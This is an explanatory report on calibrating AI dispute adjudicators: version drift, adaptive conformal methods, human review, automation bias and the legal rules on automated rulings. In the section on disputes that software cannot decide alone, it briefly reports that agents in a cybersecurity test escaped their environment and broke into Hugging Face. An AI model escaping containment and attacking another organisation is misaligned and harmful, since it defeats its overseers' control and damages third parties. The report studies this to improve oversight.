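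After the operator replaces the adjudicator model, a score of 0.95 may correspond to a different accuracy than before. The old cases and their answers are still valid, so the operator can run the new model on the whole calibration set and refit the curve without waiting for new disputes.

The mix of disputes can change even if each type remains as easy to judge as before. If the software is right on 95% of lost-parcel disputes and 80% of price disputes, it is right on 92% overall when four fifths of cases concern parcels, but on 87.5% when half do. The operator can detect this change without labels by counting the claims of each type. If the operator has calibrated each type separately, the probabilities remain correct.

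New rules change which ruling is correct. If a platform makes shops liable for every mistake by a courier, the finding that the courier erred is as reliable as before, but an order for the courier to pay is now wrong. A rule that gives an agent a new duty can also change which agent is at fault. The operator usually knows in advance when a rule will take effect, so it can have people relabel the old cases the rule affects and keep the software from ruling on new cases of that kind until the relabeling is finished.

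Parties also adapt to the adjudicator. Once firms know that software decides their disputes, they learn what kind of evidence tends to win and supply more of it, whether or not their claims are true. That evidence becomes a weaker sign of a true claim. The damage is likely to be worst among confident rulings, because a party gains most from a confident ruling in its favor. Recalibration helps only until the parties adjust again. Evidence that a party can't produce by itself, such as a message signed by the other side, should remain more reliable.

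### From 95% to 87%

The numbers in this example are invented. An operator lets its software rule alone on 200 disputes a week, all with a stated probability of 95%. With the old agents, that figure was accurate. Then a popular buying agent gets a new version, which soon appears in 40% of these disputes, and the rulings in those cases are right only 75% of the time. Overall accuracy becomes

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 75% = 87%

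The error rate rises from 5% to 13%, or from 10 wrong rulings a week to 26. The software still assigns 95% confidence to every ruling and decides 200 cases a week, so an operator that watches only the confidence scores and the automation rate will not notice the increase.

A random audit of 5% covers 10 of these rulings a week. It will find 1.3 errors in an average week instead of 0.5, which is too small a difference to notice. Suppose the operator waits until it has 100 audited rulings and investigates if 10 or more are wrong. With the new agent, this would lead to an investigation about 85% of the time, compared with less than 3% if nothing had changed. But 100 audits take ten weeks, during which the software makes about 260 wrong rulings instead of 100.

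The operator can catch the problem sooner by sorting the audited rulings by agent version. Four of the ten weekly audits involve the new version, so the operator has 25 of them after a little over six weeks, or after about nine days if there are 1,000 automatic rulings a week. If it investigates when four or more of the 25 are wrong, it will catch the problem about 90% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. That rate is for one check of one version, so an operator that checks every version every week needs a stricter limit and will have to wait longer.

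The operator could also audit new versions more heavily. If it reviewed half of the rulings that involve the new buying agent, it would have its 25 cases within a week.

### How fast the agents change

In a 2026 data insight, the research institute Epoch AI tracked which language model led its capabilities index over time. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Some models lost the lead by a difference within the margin of error.

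This measures the frontier, not how often firms replace their agents. A firm may run the same model for a year because it works. It may also rewrite its agent's instructions every week, which could change the agent's behaviour without a new model. We don't have figures for how often either happens.

New versions within a single model family come out at a similar pace. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of language models as reviewers of scientific papers, counts five versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus between February and September 2026. A firm whose agent always used the latest Opus would have changed models about every two months.

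In seven weeks, the operator in the example gets 70 audited rulings, 28 of them on the new buying agent. A 2% limit requires 149 audited rulings even if none of them is wrong, which would take 15 weeks. If the main agents changed every seven weeks, a 5% audit would never produce enough cases to calibrate on before the next change.

### When the adjudicator itself is new

The most direct evidence on new adjudicator versions is in *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, a July 2026 post on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog by Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean. All three have positions at Kleros, a company with a platform where panels of randomly selected members of the public settle disputes. They used 99 disputes between customers and Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, over problems such as unauthorised withdrawals and failed transfers. Kleros jurors had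 handled disputes of this kind, and the three gave each language model the same instructions and decision rules as the jurors had.

| Model | Customer wins | Lemon wins |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

Opus 4.7 came closer than ChatGPT to the jurors' record. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 six weeks after 4.7, and the two models agreed on 88 of the 99 cases. Of the 11 rulings that changed, 10 switched from favoring the customer to favoring Lemon, and one switched the other way.

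Some changes would occur even if the same model ran twice. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the same 50 pairs of chatbot answers ten times with its randomness setting at zero, and verdicts still flipped 6.4% of the time on average. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of individual outcomes changed between otherwise identical runs, though the two chatbots in that test were closely matched, which makes flips more likely. So 11 changes out of 99 could be noise. Their direction is harder to explain as noise, because flips between two runs of the same model are equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as lopsided as 10 to 1 would occur only about 1% of the time.

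Ast, George and Dean read the models' reasoning on the changed cases and found that Opus 4.8 put a heavier burden of proof on the customer. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer, while Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak but held that the customer hadn't proved the claim.

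The two versions differed on who should lose when the evidence is thin, which should be settled by the rules rather than by a probability. The operator could remove much of the difference by stating the burden of proof in the terms, for example that the exchange must show the customer authorised a disputed charge. The reported results cover agreement and win rates but not accuracy, so they don't show which version was right.

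They recommend that the record of each case name the model and its version, that institutions keep lists of approved models, and that parties be able to challenge a model with a known leaning. A company that knows which version favours it has an incentive to require that version in its contracts. They also suggest using large panels of different models to average out such leanings. That would help only where the leanings differ, because averaging doesn't remove mistakes the models share.

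*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* reports larger shifts. The share of papers the model would accept fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus, on 183 submissions, and by 53 points between two versions of Gemini, on 60. Rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers, and the drop persisted through three changes to the prompt and the software around the model. A threshold fitted to the earlier version would not have worked for the later one.

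Newer versions of a model can be stricter or more lenient than older ones. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models as essay markers. Severity changed in every pair, but by different amounts and in different directions, even within one model family. On a standard measure of agreement between markers, Claude Sonnet improved from version 4 to 4.5, then lost more than it had gained from 4.5 to 4.6. An operator can't assume that an update will shift scores the way the last one did or improve the adjudicator.

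*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) proposes testing the new model before it scores anything that matters. The operator keeps a fixed set of cases from its own field and runs both versions on it. If the scores have all changed but the order of the cases hasn't, a new calibration curve is enough. If the order has changed, no curve from old scores to new ones can restore it, so the operator has to score the cases again with the new model. If the new model no longer separates strong cases from weak ones, the operator shouldn't use it. A dispute operator can use its calibration set as the fixed set, and scoring it again costs little. The operator should also run the old version twice to learn how much of the difference is noise.

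### Reweighting for a known change of mix

When only the mix of disputes has changed, the operator can give its old cases new weights. Suppose the calibration set has 160 parcel disputes, of which the software got 152 right, and 40 price disputes, of which it got 32 right. The two kinds now arrive in equal numbers. Each case gets a weight equal to its kind's new share divided by its old share, which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for parcels and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for prices. The estimated accuracy is then

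(152 × 0.625 + 32 × 2.5) / 200 = 87.5%

An operator can use the same weights in a calibration curve or a conformal set. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives two conditions for weighted conformal sets. The relation between the evidence and the right answer must not have changed, and the operator must know the ratio of new to old shares or estimate it very accurately.

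A new agent version can break the first condition, for example if the same late change of address now points to a different culprit. The operator may also have nothing to reweight, because the old set contains no disputes with the new version. Even when both conditions hold, the result may rest on few cases. Here the 40 price disputes carry half the total weight, and their 80% accuracy has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

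### Adjusting after every outcome

Adaptive conformal inference, the method that Gibbs and Candès introduce, doesn't need to know what has changed. It builds a set of suspects for each case, as ordinary conformal prediction does, but adjusts the tolerance after learning whether the set contained the responsible agent:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, α_t is the tolerance used for case t, and γ is the step size. The error term err_t is 1 if the set for case t missed the responsible agent and 0 if it didn't.

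With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, each miss lowers the tolerance by 0.00475 and each hit raises it by 0.00025. Nineteen hits therefore cancel one miss, which is a 5% miss rate. If a new agent version causes more misses, the tolerance falls and the sets grow. If the software rules only when one suspect remains in the set, larger sets send more cases to people.

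Gibbs and Candès prove that the average miss rate approaches the target whatever happens to the data. After T cases, it differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

where α₁ is the starting tolerance. With the values above and a starting tolerance of 0.05, this is 191/T, so a guarantee to within one percentage point takes about 19,000 cases. A step size of 0.05 cuts that to 2,000, but the tolerance then swings more from case to case. The formula covers the worst case, and the method can adapt much faster than that in practice. The researchers tested it on forecasts of how much share prices would move. For Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, forecast ranges with a fixed tolerance failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ones stayed close to their target. The paper's main figure shows four of twelve stocks, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them,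 but the adaptive method did well on all twelve.

The original analysis of how closely the method tracks a shift assumed that the size of the shift was known. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a follow-up by the same researchers, removes that assumption with a method that adapts when the size of the shift changes.

The guarantee is an average over all cases. If old agents make up 60% of disputes and the new version 40%, the sets could miss 1% of the time for the old agents and 11% for the new one and still meet the 5% target.

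A larger difficulty for disputes is that the formula needs err_t. In the stock market, each day's price movement becomes known, but nobody tells the operator whether an automatic ruling was right. If the operator counted every unappealed ruling as correct, 200 such rulings a week would raise the tolerance from 5% to 10% in the first week. The sets would shrink, the software would decide more cases, and even fewer errors would come to light. If the operator counted only appealed rulings, most of the known outcomes would be errors, and the tolerance would soon be so low that every case went to a person.

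*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that existing methods for data that can change in any way typically assume the true answer appears every time, and it addresses a setting where the answer appears less often. In earlier work of this kind, the answer appears only when the prediction set contains it. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) uses a version of the formula that moves the tolerance only when an outcome becomes known. It also extends the theory to late outcomes, but its experiments cover only a one-round delay, and disputes that take weeks to review would need a longer one.

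*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) comes closest to the operator's situation, because it assumes that automatic decisions may never get a label. Its method can therefore obtain the outcome of a case instead of deciding it automatically. In a dispute system, that means sending some cases to a reviewer to check whether the software's tolerance is still right.

Random audits can supply the missing outcomes, but using them in the formula can make the tolerance jump. If the operator gives each ruling in a 5% audit its usual weight of 20, one audited miss lowers the tolerance by 0.095, from 0.05 to below zero. Every set then includes every suspect, so about the next 180 cases go to people before the tolerance is positive again. A smaller step size avoids these jumps but slows the system's response to a new agent. Audits probably work better for alerting the operator than for adjusting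 the tolerance automatically.

### Learning from each human review

A fixed threshold doesn't improve with use, even if people correct the software every day. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CARE that learns from those corrections. It handles yes-or-no decisions and works with any model that gives a probability and a confidence score.

CARE first adjusts the model's answer using a statistical estimate of how human answers have differed from the model's on similar cases. For example, if reviewers have repeatedly overruled the model on address changes, CARE corrects the model's answer in the next address-change case. If the adjusted confidence is below the threshold for that case, a person decides, and CARE uses that person's answer for further learning.

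When a model keeps learning, a threshold fitted to last week's version may be wrong for this week's, so CARE recalibrates after each update. It keeps several copies of the model, each trained without one group of reviewed cases, and tests each copy on the group left out. Every human answer can then be used for both learning and calibration. Because reviewed cases aren't typical, CARE also weights each one based on how likely it was to be picked for review, much as an operator weights audited rulings.

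Under the researchers' assumptions, CARE provably keeps the chance of a wrong final decision below a chosen limit at every point in time, not just on average over the long run. In tests on predicting collisions in driving simulations, detecting hate speech, spotting hazards in workplace videos and deciding whether a robot should carry out an instruction, it cut human queries by 25% to 81% compared with other methods. The table shows results for a limit of 5%. The fixed threshold uses the approach of Jung and colleagues, without learning, and its share includes the cases that people label in advance. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

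| Task | Sent to a human: fixed threshold | Sent to a human: CARE | CARE's errors, all decisions | CARE's errors, automatic decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 50.3% | 26.6% | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| Hate speech (one detector) | 54.0% | 21.5% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| Workplace hazards | 57.1% | 21.7% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| Robot instructions | 90.5% | 50.8% | 4.8% | 9.7% |

The 5% error limit covers all decisions, including those made by people, which CARE always counts as correct. On the robot task, where people decided half the cases, nearly 10% of the automatic decisions were wrong even though the system met its limit. A dispute operator that promises a 5% error rate on automated rulings would need a stricter limit.

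CARE sent a smaller share of cases to humans as it learned. On the collision task, it escalated 43.8% of the first 1,000 cases and 25.6% of the last 1,000, while the adjusted model's own error rate fell from 13.1% to 8.6%.

CARE's guarantee assumes that the mix of cases stays the same over time and that the human is always right. Both were true in the experiments. The researchers shuffled each dataset, so late cases were no different from early ones, and the "human" was the dataset's reference answer or, for collisions, a more detailed simulation. Only CARE itself changed over time. Its recalibration accounts for the effects of its own learning, but the tests don't show how well it would work with a new version of the buying agent.

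CARE might work badly in the 95% example. The software is just as confident about the new agent's cases, so CARE would decide them alone and get no corrections to learn from. The design allows a rule that sends some confident cases to a person so that CARE can learn from them, but in the experiments CARE sent only the cases it was unsure about. The researchers also used approximations when calculating the weights, so the tests don't match the proof exactly. An operator that adopted CARE for disputes should add random audits and feed the results back into it.

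### Scheduled recalibration and probation

The simplest remedy is to refit the calibration curve on a schedule, such as once a month, using recent cases. This assumes that the agents change slowly relative to the time needed to collect those cases. Suppose the operator in the example refits six weeks after the new buying agent arrives, using the last 12 weeks of audits. Half of those audits predate the change, so the refitted accuracy is about 91%, while the real figure is 87% overall and 75% for cases involving the new agent. A shorter window would contain fewer old cases, but the smaller sample would make the estimate less precise. It also makes sense to refit after known events, such as an update to a widely used agent.

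Alternatively, the operator can put each new agent version on probation, with a person deciding every dispute that involves it until there are enough cases to judge by. The adjudicator runs in shadow mode on these disputes. In the example, the new version accounts for 80 of the 200 rulings a week that the software would have made alone. To support a 5% error limit for that version, the operator needs 181 cases with no more than four errors. Collecting them takes just over two weeks on probation, compared with 45 weeks under a 5% audit.

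With a version as troublesome as this one, about 20 of the first 80 rulings would be wrong, and the operator would know within a week to keep sending those disputes to people. At 27 minutes and $20 each, the extra reviews take 36 hours a week and cost $1,600. If the reviewers are always right, they prevent 20 wrong rulings that would cost $200 each, or $4,000 in total. If the new version were no different from the old one, they would prevent four wrong rulings, saving $800. Probation is therefore a form of insurance that costs more than it saves when an update is harmless.

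Probation also works only if the operator can tell when an agent has changed. Platforms can require agents to sign their logs with a version number, but a firm can edit its agent's instructions, or its supplier can replace the underlying model, without changing that number. Such changes don't trigger probation, so the operator has to rely on random audits to catch them.

Calibration is harder for agents that rarely appear in disputes. If a small shop's agent appears in five disputes a week, collecting 181 cases takes 36 weeks, and the shop will probably have updated its agent by then. The operator could pool all agents that run on the same underlying model, but it would have to check that they fail in similar ways. Without pooling, these agents never leave probation, and people keep deciding their disputes.

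## What does human review add, and when must a human decide?

Human review adds the most when the reviewer can get evidence the software never had. In the grinder case, the reviewer asked the courier for the original amendment message and found the seller's signature on it. A reviewer who only reread the same three logs might have done no better than the software. The evidence on how people review a machine's findings comes from medicine and the labelling of failed agent runs, not from disputes between agents.

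### How often reviewers are wrong

The cost rule includes the reviewer's error rate, which an operator has to measure. Labelling work suggests this rate won't be close to zero. Chen and colleagues' annotators fell well short of full agreement on which agent was at fault, and the people in Jung and colleagues' test disagreed more on the cases the software declined to judge.

One way to estimate the rate is to give the same case to two reviewers without telling either of them. If there are two suspects and each reviewer errs independently with probability h, they agree with probability

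A = (1 − h)² + h²

An agreement rate of 90.5% therefore implies that each reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, and a rate of 82% implies 10%. The real error rate is probably higher, because reviewers can make the same mistake, such as believing the same forged delivery notice. So the operator should also slip rehearsal cases with known answers into the queue. As with software, it takes 59 of these without a mistake to support an error rate of at most 5%.

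### Showing the draft ruling or withholding it

People tend to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites seven works on it, including a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggested ratings, some deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience were right far less often when the suggestion was wrong, and the least experienced did worst.

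Whether an operator should show its reviewers the draft depends on how often the draft is right. Suppose that a reviewer working alone names the right agent in 85% of cases. With the draft in view, the same reviewer is right 95% of the time when the draft is right and 55% of the time when it is wrong. These numbers are invented. If p is the probability that the draft is right, the reviewer who sees it is right with probability

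0.95p + 0.55(1 − p) = 0.55 + 0.40p

Seeing the draft raises the reviewer's accuracy above 85% only if p is above 0.75. When p is 0.90, accuracy rises to 91%, but when p is 0.60, it falls to 79%. Escalated cases have low values of p, so drafts may do the most harm in the cases that people review. An operator could find its own break-even point by showing the draft in a random half of escalated cases and withholding it in the rest.

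As a compromise, the reviewer can record a finding first, then read the draft and give a reason for any change. This takes longer, but the draft might cite a log line the reviewer missed. The first finding also gives the operator an independent answer to use for calibration.

LaRocco and colleagues asked 136 US clinicians who can prescribe drugs what they would want to see when an AI agent passes them a case. If the agent was unsure because several drugs were defensible, 71% wanted a summary of the options with confidence values, and 15% wanted only the patient's data. If the agent was unsure because it had rarely seen such a patient, 37% wanted the options and 47% wanted only the data. The survey measured preferences and didn't test which display leads to better decisions, but the distinction makes sense for disputes. A list of competing readings could help a reviewer when an order for a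 hotel in "Portland" is ambiguous. If the adjudicator is unsure because an agent's new version behaves in an unfamiliar way, its ranking of which agents may be at fault is much less useful.

### Ten thousand disputes a day

Suppose an operator receives 10,000 disputes a day, escalates half of them and spends 15 minutes on each review. The 5,000 reviews take 1,250 hours. If each reviewer spends six hours of a shift on cases, the operator needs about 208 reviewers on duty every day, or about 292 on its payroll if each works five days a week. At $45 an hour, the reviews cost $56,250 a day, or more than $20 million a year. Auditing 5% of the automatic rulings would take about ten more reviewers on duty each day.

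If a new version of a popular buying agent raises escalations to 6,000 a day, the backlog grows by 1,000 cases a day and reaches 30,000 after a month. That is six days of work, so buyers wait almost a week longer for refunds, and firms may delete logs in the meantime. To keep up without hiring, the reviewers would have to spend only 12.5 minutes on each case. They would probably first stop asking for missing records, because replies take time, and would then lose their main advantage over the software.

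Rushed reviews also distort the cost rule. With 15-minute reviews and a 5% error rate, the threshold for a $200 dispute is about 0.89. If shorter reviews are wrong 15% of the time, the threshold falls to about 0.80, and more cases are automated even though the software is no better. An operator that underfunds its reviewers can then use the resulting errors to justify replacing them. It should calculate the threshold from the error rate of properly staffed reviews.

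Lowering the threshold is also the quickest way to clear a queue. Suppose 1,000 of the 6,000 cases escalated each day have probabilities between 0.85 and 0.90, with an average of 0.87. Cutting the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 stops the backlog from growing, but the software then gets about 130 of those cases wrong each day, while careful reviewers would get 50 wrong. Managers can see the queue, but they won't see most of the 80 extra errors, because many losing parties never appeal. The operator could commit in its terms to changing the threshold only after a new test on cases with known answers.

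Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that monitoring might not be effective for agents that act at unprecedented speed and scale. But some of the volume will be the same error repeated. In a podcast that Consumer Finance Monitor summarises, Bridget McCormack and the law professor David Hoffman discuss errors that agents replicate across thousands or even millions of transactions. If 800 escalated disputes come from one faulty update at one shop, an investigator can establish the cause once, and reviewers then only have to check that each dispute came from that update. A mistake about the cause would affect all 800 disputes, so the investigation deserves far more than 15 minutes.

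### What the law requires

The main rules differ in whether they cover disputes between firms.

| Rule | Dispute between two firms | Dispute involving an individual |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Does not apply | Protects the individual |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Apply if the outcome has legal effects | Apply if the outcome has legal effects |
| US Federal Arbitration Act | Applies if the parties agreed to arbitrate | Applies if the parties agreed to arbitrate |
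| California's ban on delegating decisions to AI | Binds the arbitrator | Binds the arbitrator |

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must still be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision, according to the text in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

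The woman who bought the grinder could have this right if the regulation covers her purchase. The shop and the courier wouldn't, unless one of them is a sole trader. A binding ruling on her refund probably has legal effects, but it is less clear whether a platform's provisional decision does when she can still go to court. Where the right applies, it doesn't depend on the AI's level of confidence in its ruling. An appeal heard only by AI panels, which ADRP allows for small sums, probably wouldn't satisfy it.

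A human signature may not be enough either. Under the UK's version of the regulation, the test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement", as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A* shows. A reviewer who approves 200 drafts an hour would have trouble meeting that test.

The AI Act covers firms as well as individuals. It classes AI systems as high-risk if a court uses them to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to the facts, or if they are for use "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution" (quoted in Aceris Law's *Who Bears Responsibility for AI in Arbitration?*, 2026). *Recital 61*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble (reproduced by DATUREX), limits the alternative dispute resolution category to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. Under the same recital, AI may support judges, but final decision-making must remain human-driven.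 The effect of this rule on private arbitration is uncertain because it refers to judges, and because recitals guide how an act is read but don't create duties.

Systems classed as high-risk are allowed, but they must meet requirements for risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. Under this year's amendments, these requirements apply to dispute systems from 2 December 2027, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

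The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) would read the dispute-resolution clause broadly. Aceris Law reports that they cover institutions that arbitrate between businesses, and that they list software that drafts small-claims decisions as an example of high-risk AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a system remains high-risk even if a human reviewer is added. The guidelines won't be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. In July, sixteen arbitral institutions, including the American Arbitration Association, objected that they only administer cases and that the tribunals that decide them should be responsible, an objection that an operator whose software issues the ruling could hardly make.

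US courts can set aside an arbitration award under the Federal Arbitration Act for fraud or corruption, for an arbitrator's evident bias or misconduct, or because the arbitrator exceeded the powers the parties granted. An ordinary mistake about who caused a loss is not one of these grounds. The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government, in *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), that courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and he doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough to set aside an award. Another law professor, Amy Schmitz, questions whether courts would enforce an award that no human had signed off on.

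A federal court dismissed the first challenge to an arbitration award over alleged AI use without deciding whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether that would have mattered. John LaPaglia, a customer of the video game company Valve, claimed about $3,267 in damages for higher prices and lost in arbitration in January 2025. He asked the court to set the award aside, arguing among other things that the arbitrator had outsourced the decision to AI. In December 2025, the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, because his request raised no question of federal law and an award of zero dollars couldn't meet the requirement that more than $75,000 be at stake (*Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation*, 2025). According to Valve, a state court in Washington had already confirmed the award.

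The same obstacle would keep most disputes over parcels out of federal court, leaving them to state courts and state law. On 30 September 2026, California enacted a law that bars arbitrators from delegating any part of the decision-making process to generative AI (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). An arbitrator who wants to rely on AI-generated information from outside the record must first tell the parties and, as far as practical, let them comment.

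An earlier version of the bill also directed arbitrators to avoid giving AI any task that could influence a decision, Law360 reported in January. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) concluded at the time that California arbitrations couldn't use the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator. The enacted text omits that broader wording, so it is uncertain whether a human arbitrator may start from an AI-written draft award. Letting software issue the award alone looks much harder to defend in a California arbitration. Horton notes that federal law might override a complete state ban.

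### Disputes that software should not decide alone

A calibrated probability means little without similar findings to check it against. If the adjudicator gives a score of 0.97 to a dispute unlike any in its calibration set, that number is only a raw score.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The benchmarks for failure attribution cover teams of agents that failed at a task, so they are no guide to a case where agents attacked another company. Identifying which agent was at fault wouldn't settle a dispute either, because all the agents had the same principal. The ruling would depend on how people had designed the test, what they should have foreseen and how well Hugging Face had protected itself, and most of that can't be determined from the agents' logs.

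JAMS's *AI-on-AI Incidents* treats the attack as the first of a new kind of dispute, in which one organisation's AI harms another organisation that may have no contract with it. Without a contract, the parties have no agreed rules or adjudicator. JAMS argues that litigation suits such cases poorly because only a few engineers on each side understand the causes, each company has reason to describe its own conduct favourably, and damages don't prevent the next incident. JAMS instead recommends mediation with joint technical sessions, in which neutral experts help both sides reach a shared account of what happened without putting trade secrets on the public record. The parties could then agree on how to test agents and warn each other.

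JAMS sells mediation, so its preference is unsurprising. The article concedes that mediation can't replace forensic investigation, reports to regulators or the rights of people who didn't take part. Joint fact-finding is still a good idea whoever makes the final decision, because neither company holds all the evidence. It could also produce a well-documented case with a cause that both sides accept, which later calibration needs.

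There are other reasons to reserve a dispute for people. If a wrong ruling could ruin a firm, good average accuracy over many cases offers little reassurance, and an expensive review is easy to justify. A ruling may also harm someone who can't submit a log or appeal, such as the courier when only two parties can take part. If the parties disagree about what a rule means, more evidence about the logs won't settle the question, and the answer will affect later claims. A person can invite the missing party to take part or publish reasons that others can challenge.

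An operator has to write these reservations as conditions that ordinary code can check. For example, the operator could escalate every dispute above $10,000, every type of claim with fewer than 50 past cases, every file where a firm that isn't a party appears in the logs, and every case that depends on an undefined word such as "reasonable". These numbers are illustrative. Such a list will miss some novel cases, and it helps only if the reviewers have the time and skill to do better than the software.

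For small claims, the realistic alternative to an automated ruling may be no ruling. Suppose 1,000 buyers each claim $30 and 700 of the claims are valid. If nobody rules, those 700 buyers lose $21,000 in total. Software that is right 85% of the time would decide $4,500 worth of claims wrongly. Reviewers who are right 95% of the time would decide only $1,500 worth wrongly, but at $20 a case they would cost $20,000. For claims like these, automation with a low-cost way to reach a human makes sense even when the software is far from perfect. The argument is weaker if an operator could afford human review but has chosen not to offer it.

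### Who should set the threshold

The operator has the data to choose the escalation threshold, but it also saves money on every case it doesn't escalate. LaRocco and colleagues asked clinicians who should set the confidence level below which an AI prescriber must hand a case to a person. No single option won a majority. Regulators, independent clinical boards and bodies that represent several groups together got 59.5% of the answers, while AI companies got 5.3%. Most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system, and prescribing can injure people, unlike a dispute over a lost parcel. Still, the distrust of letting the developer decide could well extend to disputes between agents, because the conflict of interest is similar.

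For disputes, it seems best for a body that doesn't profit from automation, such as a regulator or a board that includes both buyers and sellers, to set the maximum error rate for automatic rulings. The operator would then find the confidence threshold that meets this limit and retest it after each model change. If the outside body set the threshold itself, at 0.90 for example, the error rate at that threshold could change after a model update.

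The operator should publish the error limit, the current threshold, the share of cases it automates and the results of its random audits, with separate figures for each kind of party. An occasional buyer has no other way to find out how often the software is wrong. Publishing the figures might teach frequent users how to write claims that score well, but they can already learn much of that from their own wins and losses.

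### What a party needs for an appeal

Courts correct so few mistakes of fact in arbitration awards that the operator's own appeal process may be a party's only real chance to get one corrected. LaPaglia had to argue from supposed signs of AI writing in the text of the award. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) calls his claim "iffy", partly because he cited ChatGPT's assessment that AI had probably written the award. If a notice had stated what the software did, he would not have had to guess.

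Such a notice should give the calibrated probability, the error record for similar cases and the evidence behind the finding. The error record matters because an average can mislead, as it did for couriers in the rehearsal cases. A courier that sees only "85%" may give up, but it has good reason to look for more evidence if it also learns that only 11 of 20 such findings against couriers were right.

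If the logs conflict, the notice should also state which one the adjudicator relied on. If the software had ruled alone in the grinder case, the shop would have needed to know that the finding rested on the courier's record of a 10:09 amendment. It could then have demanded the signed message or produced its own. If a log contains trade secrets, the operator can disclose only the lines it relied on, or let a neutral expert check the rest.

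The human who hears the appeal should decide on the evidence, including anything new, before seeing the software's probability score. The score, whether high or low, isn't a reason to uphold or reverse a ruling. A fee would discourage hopeless appeals, but the operator should refund it when the appeal succeeds.
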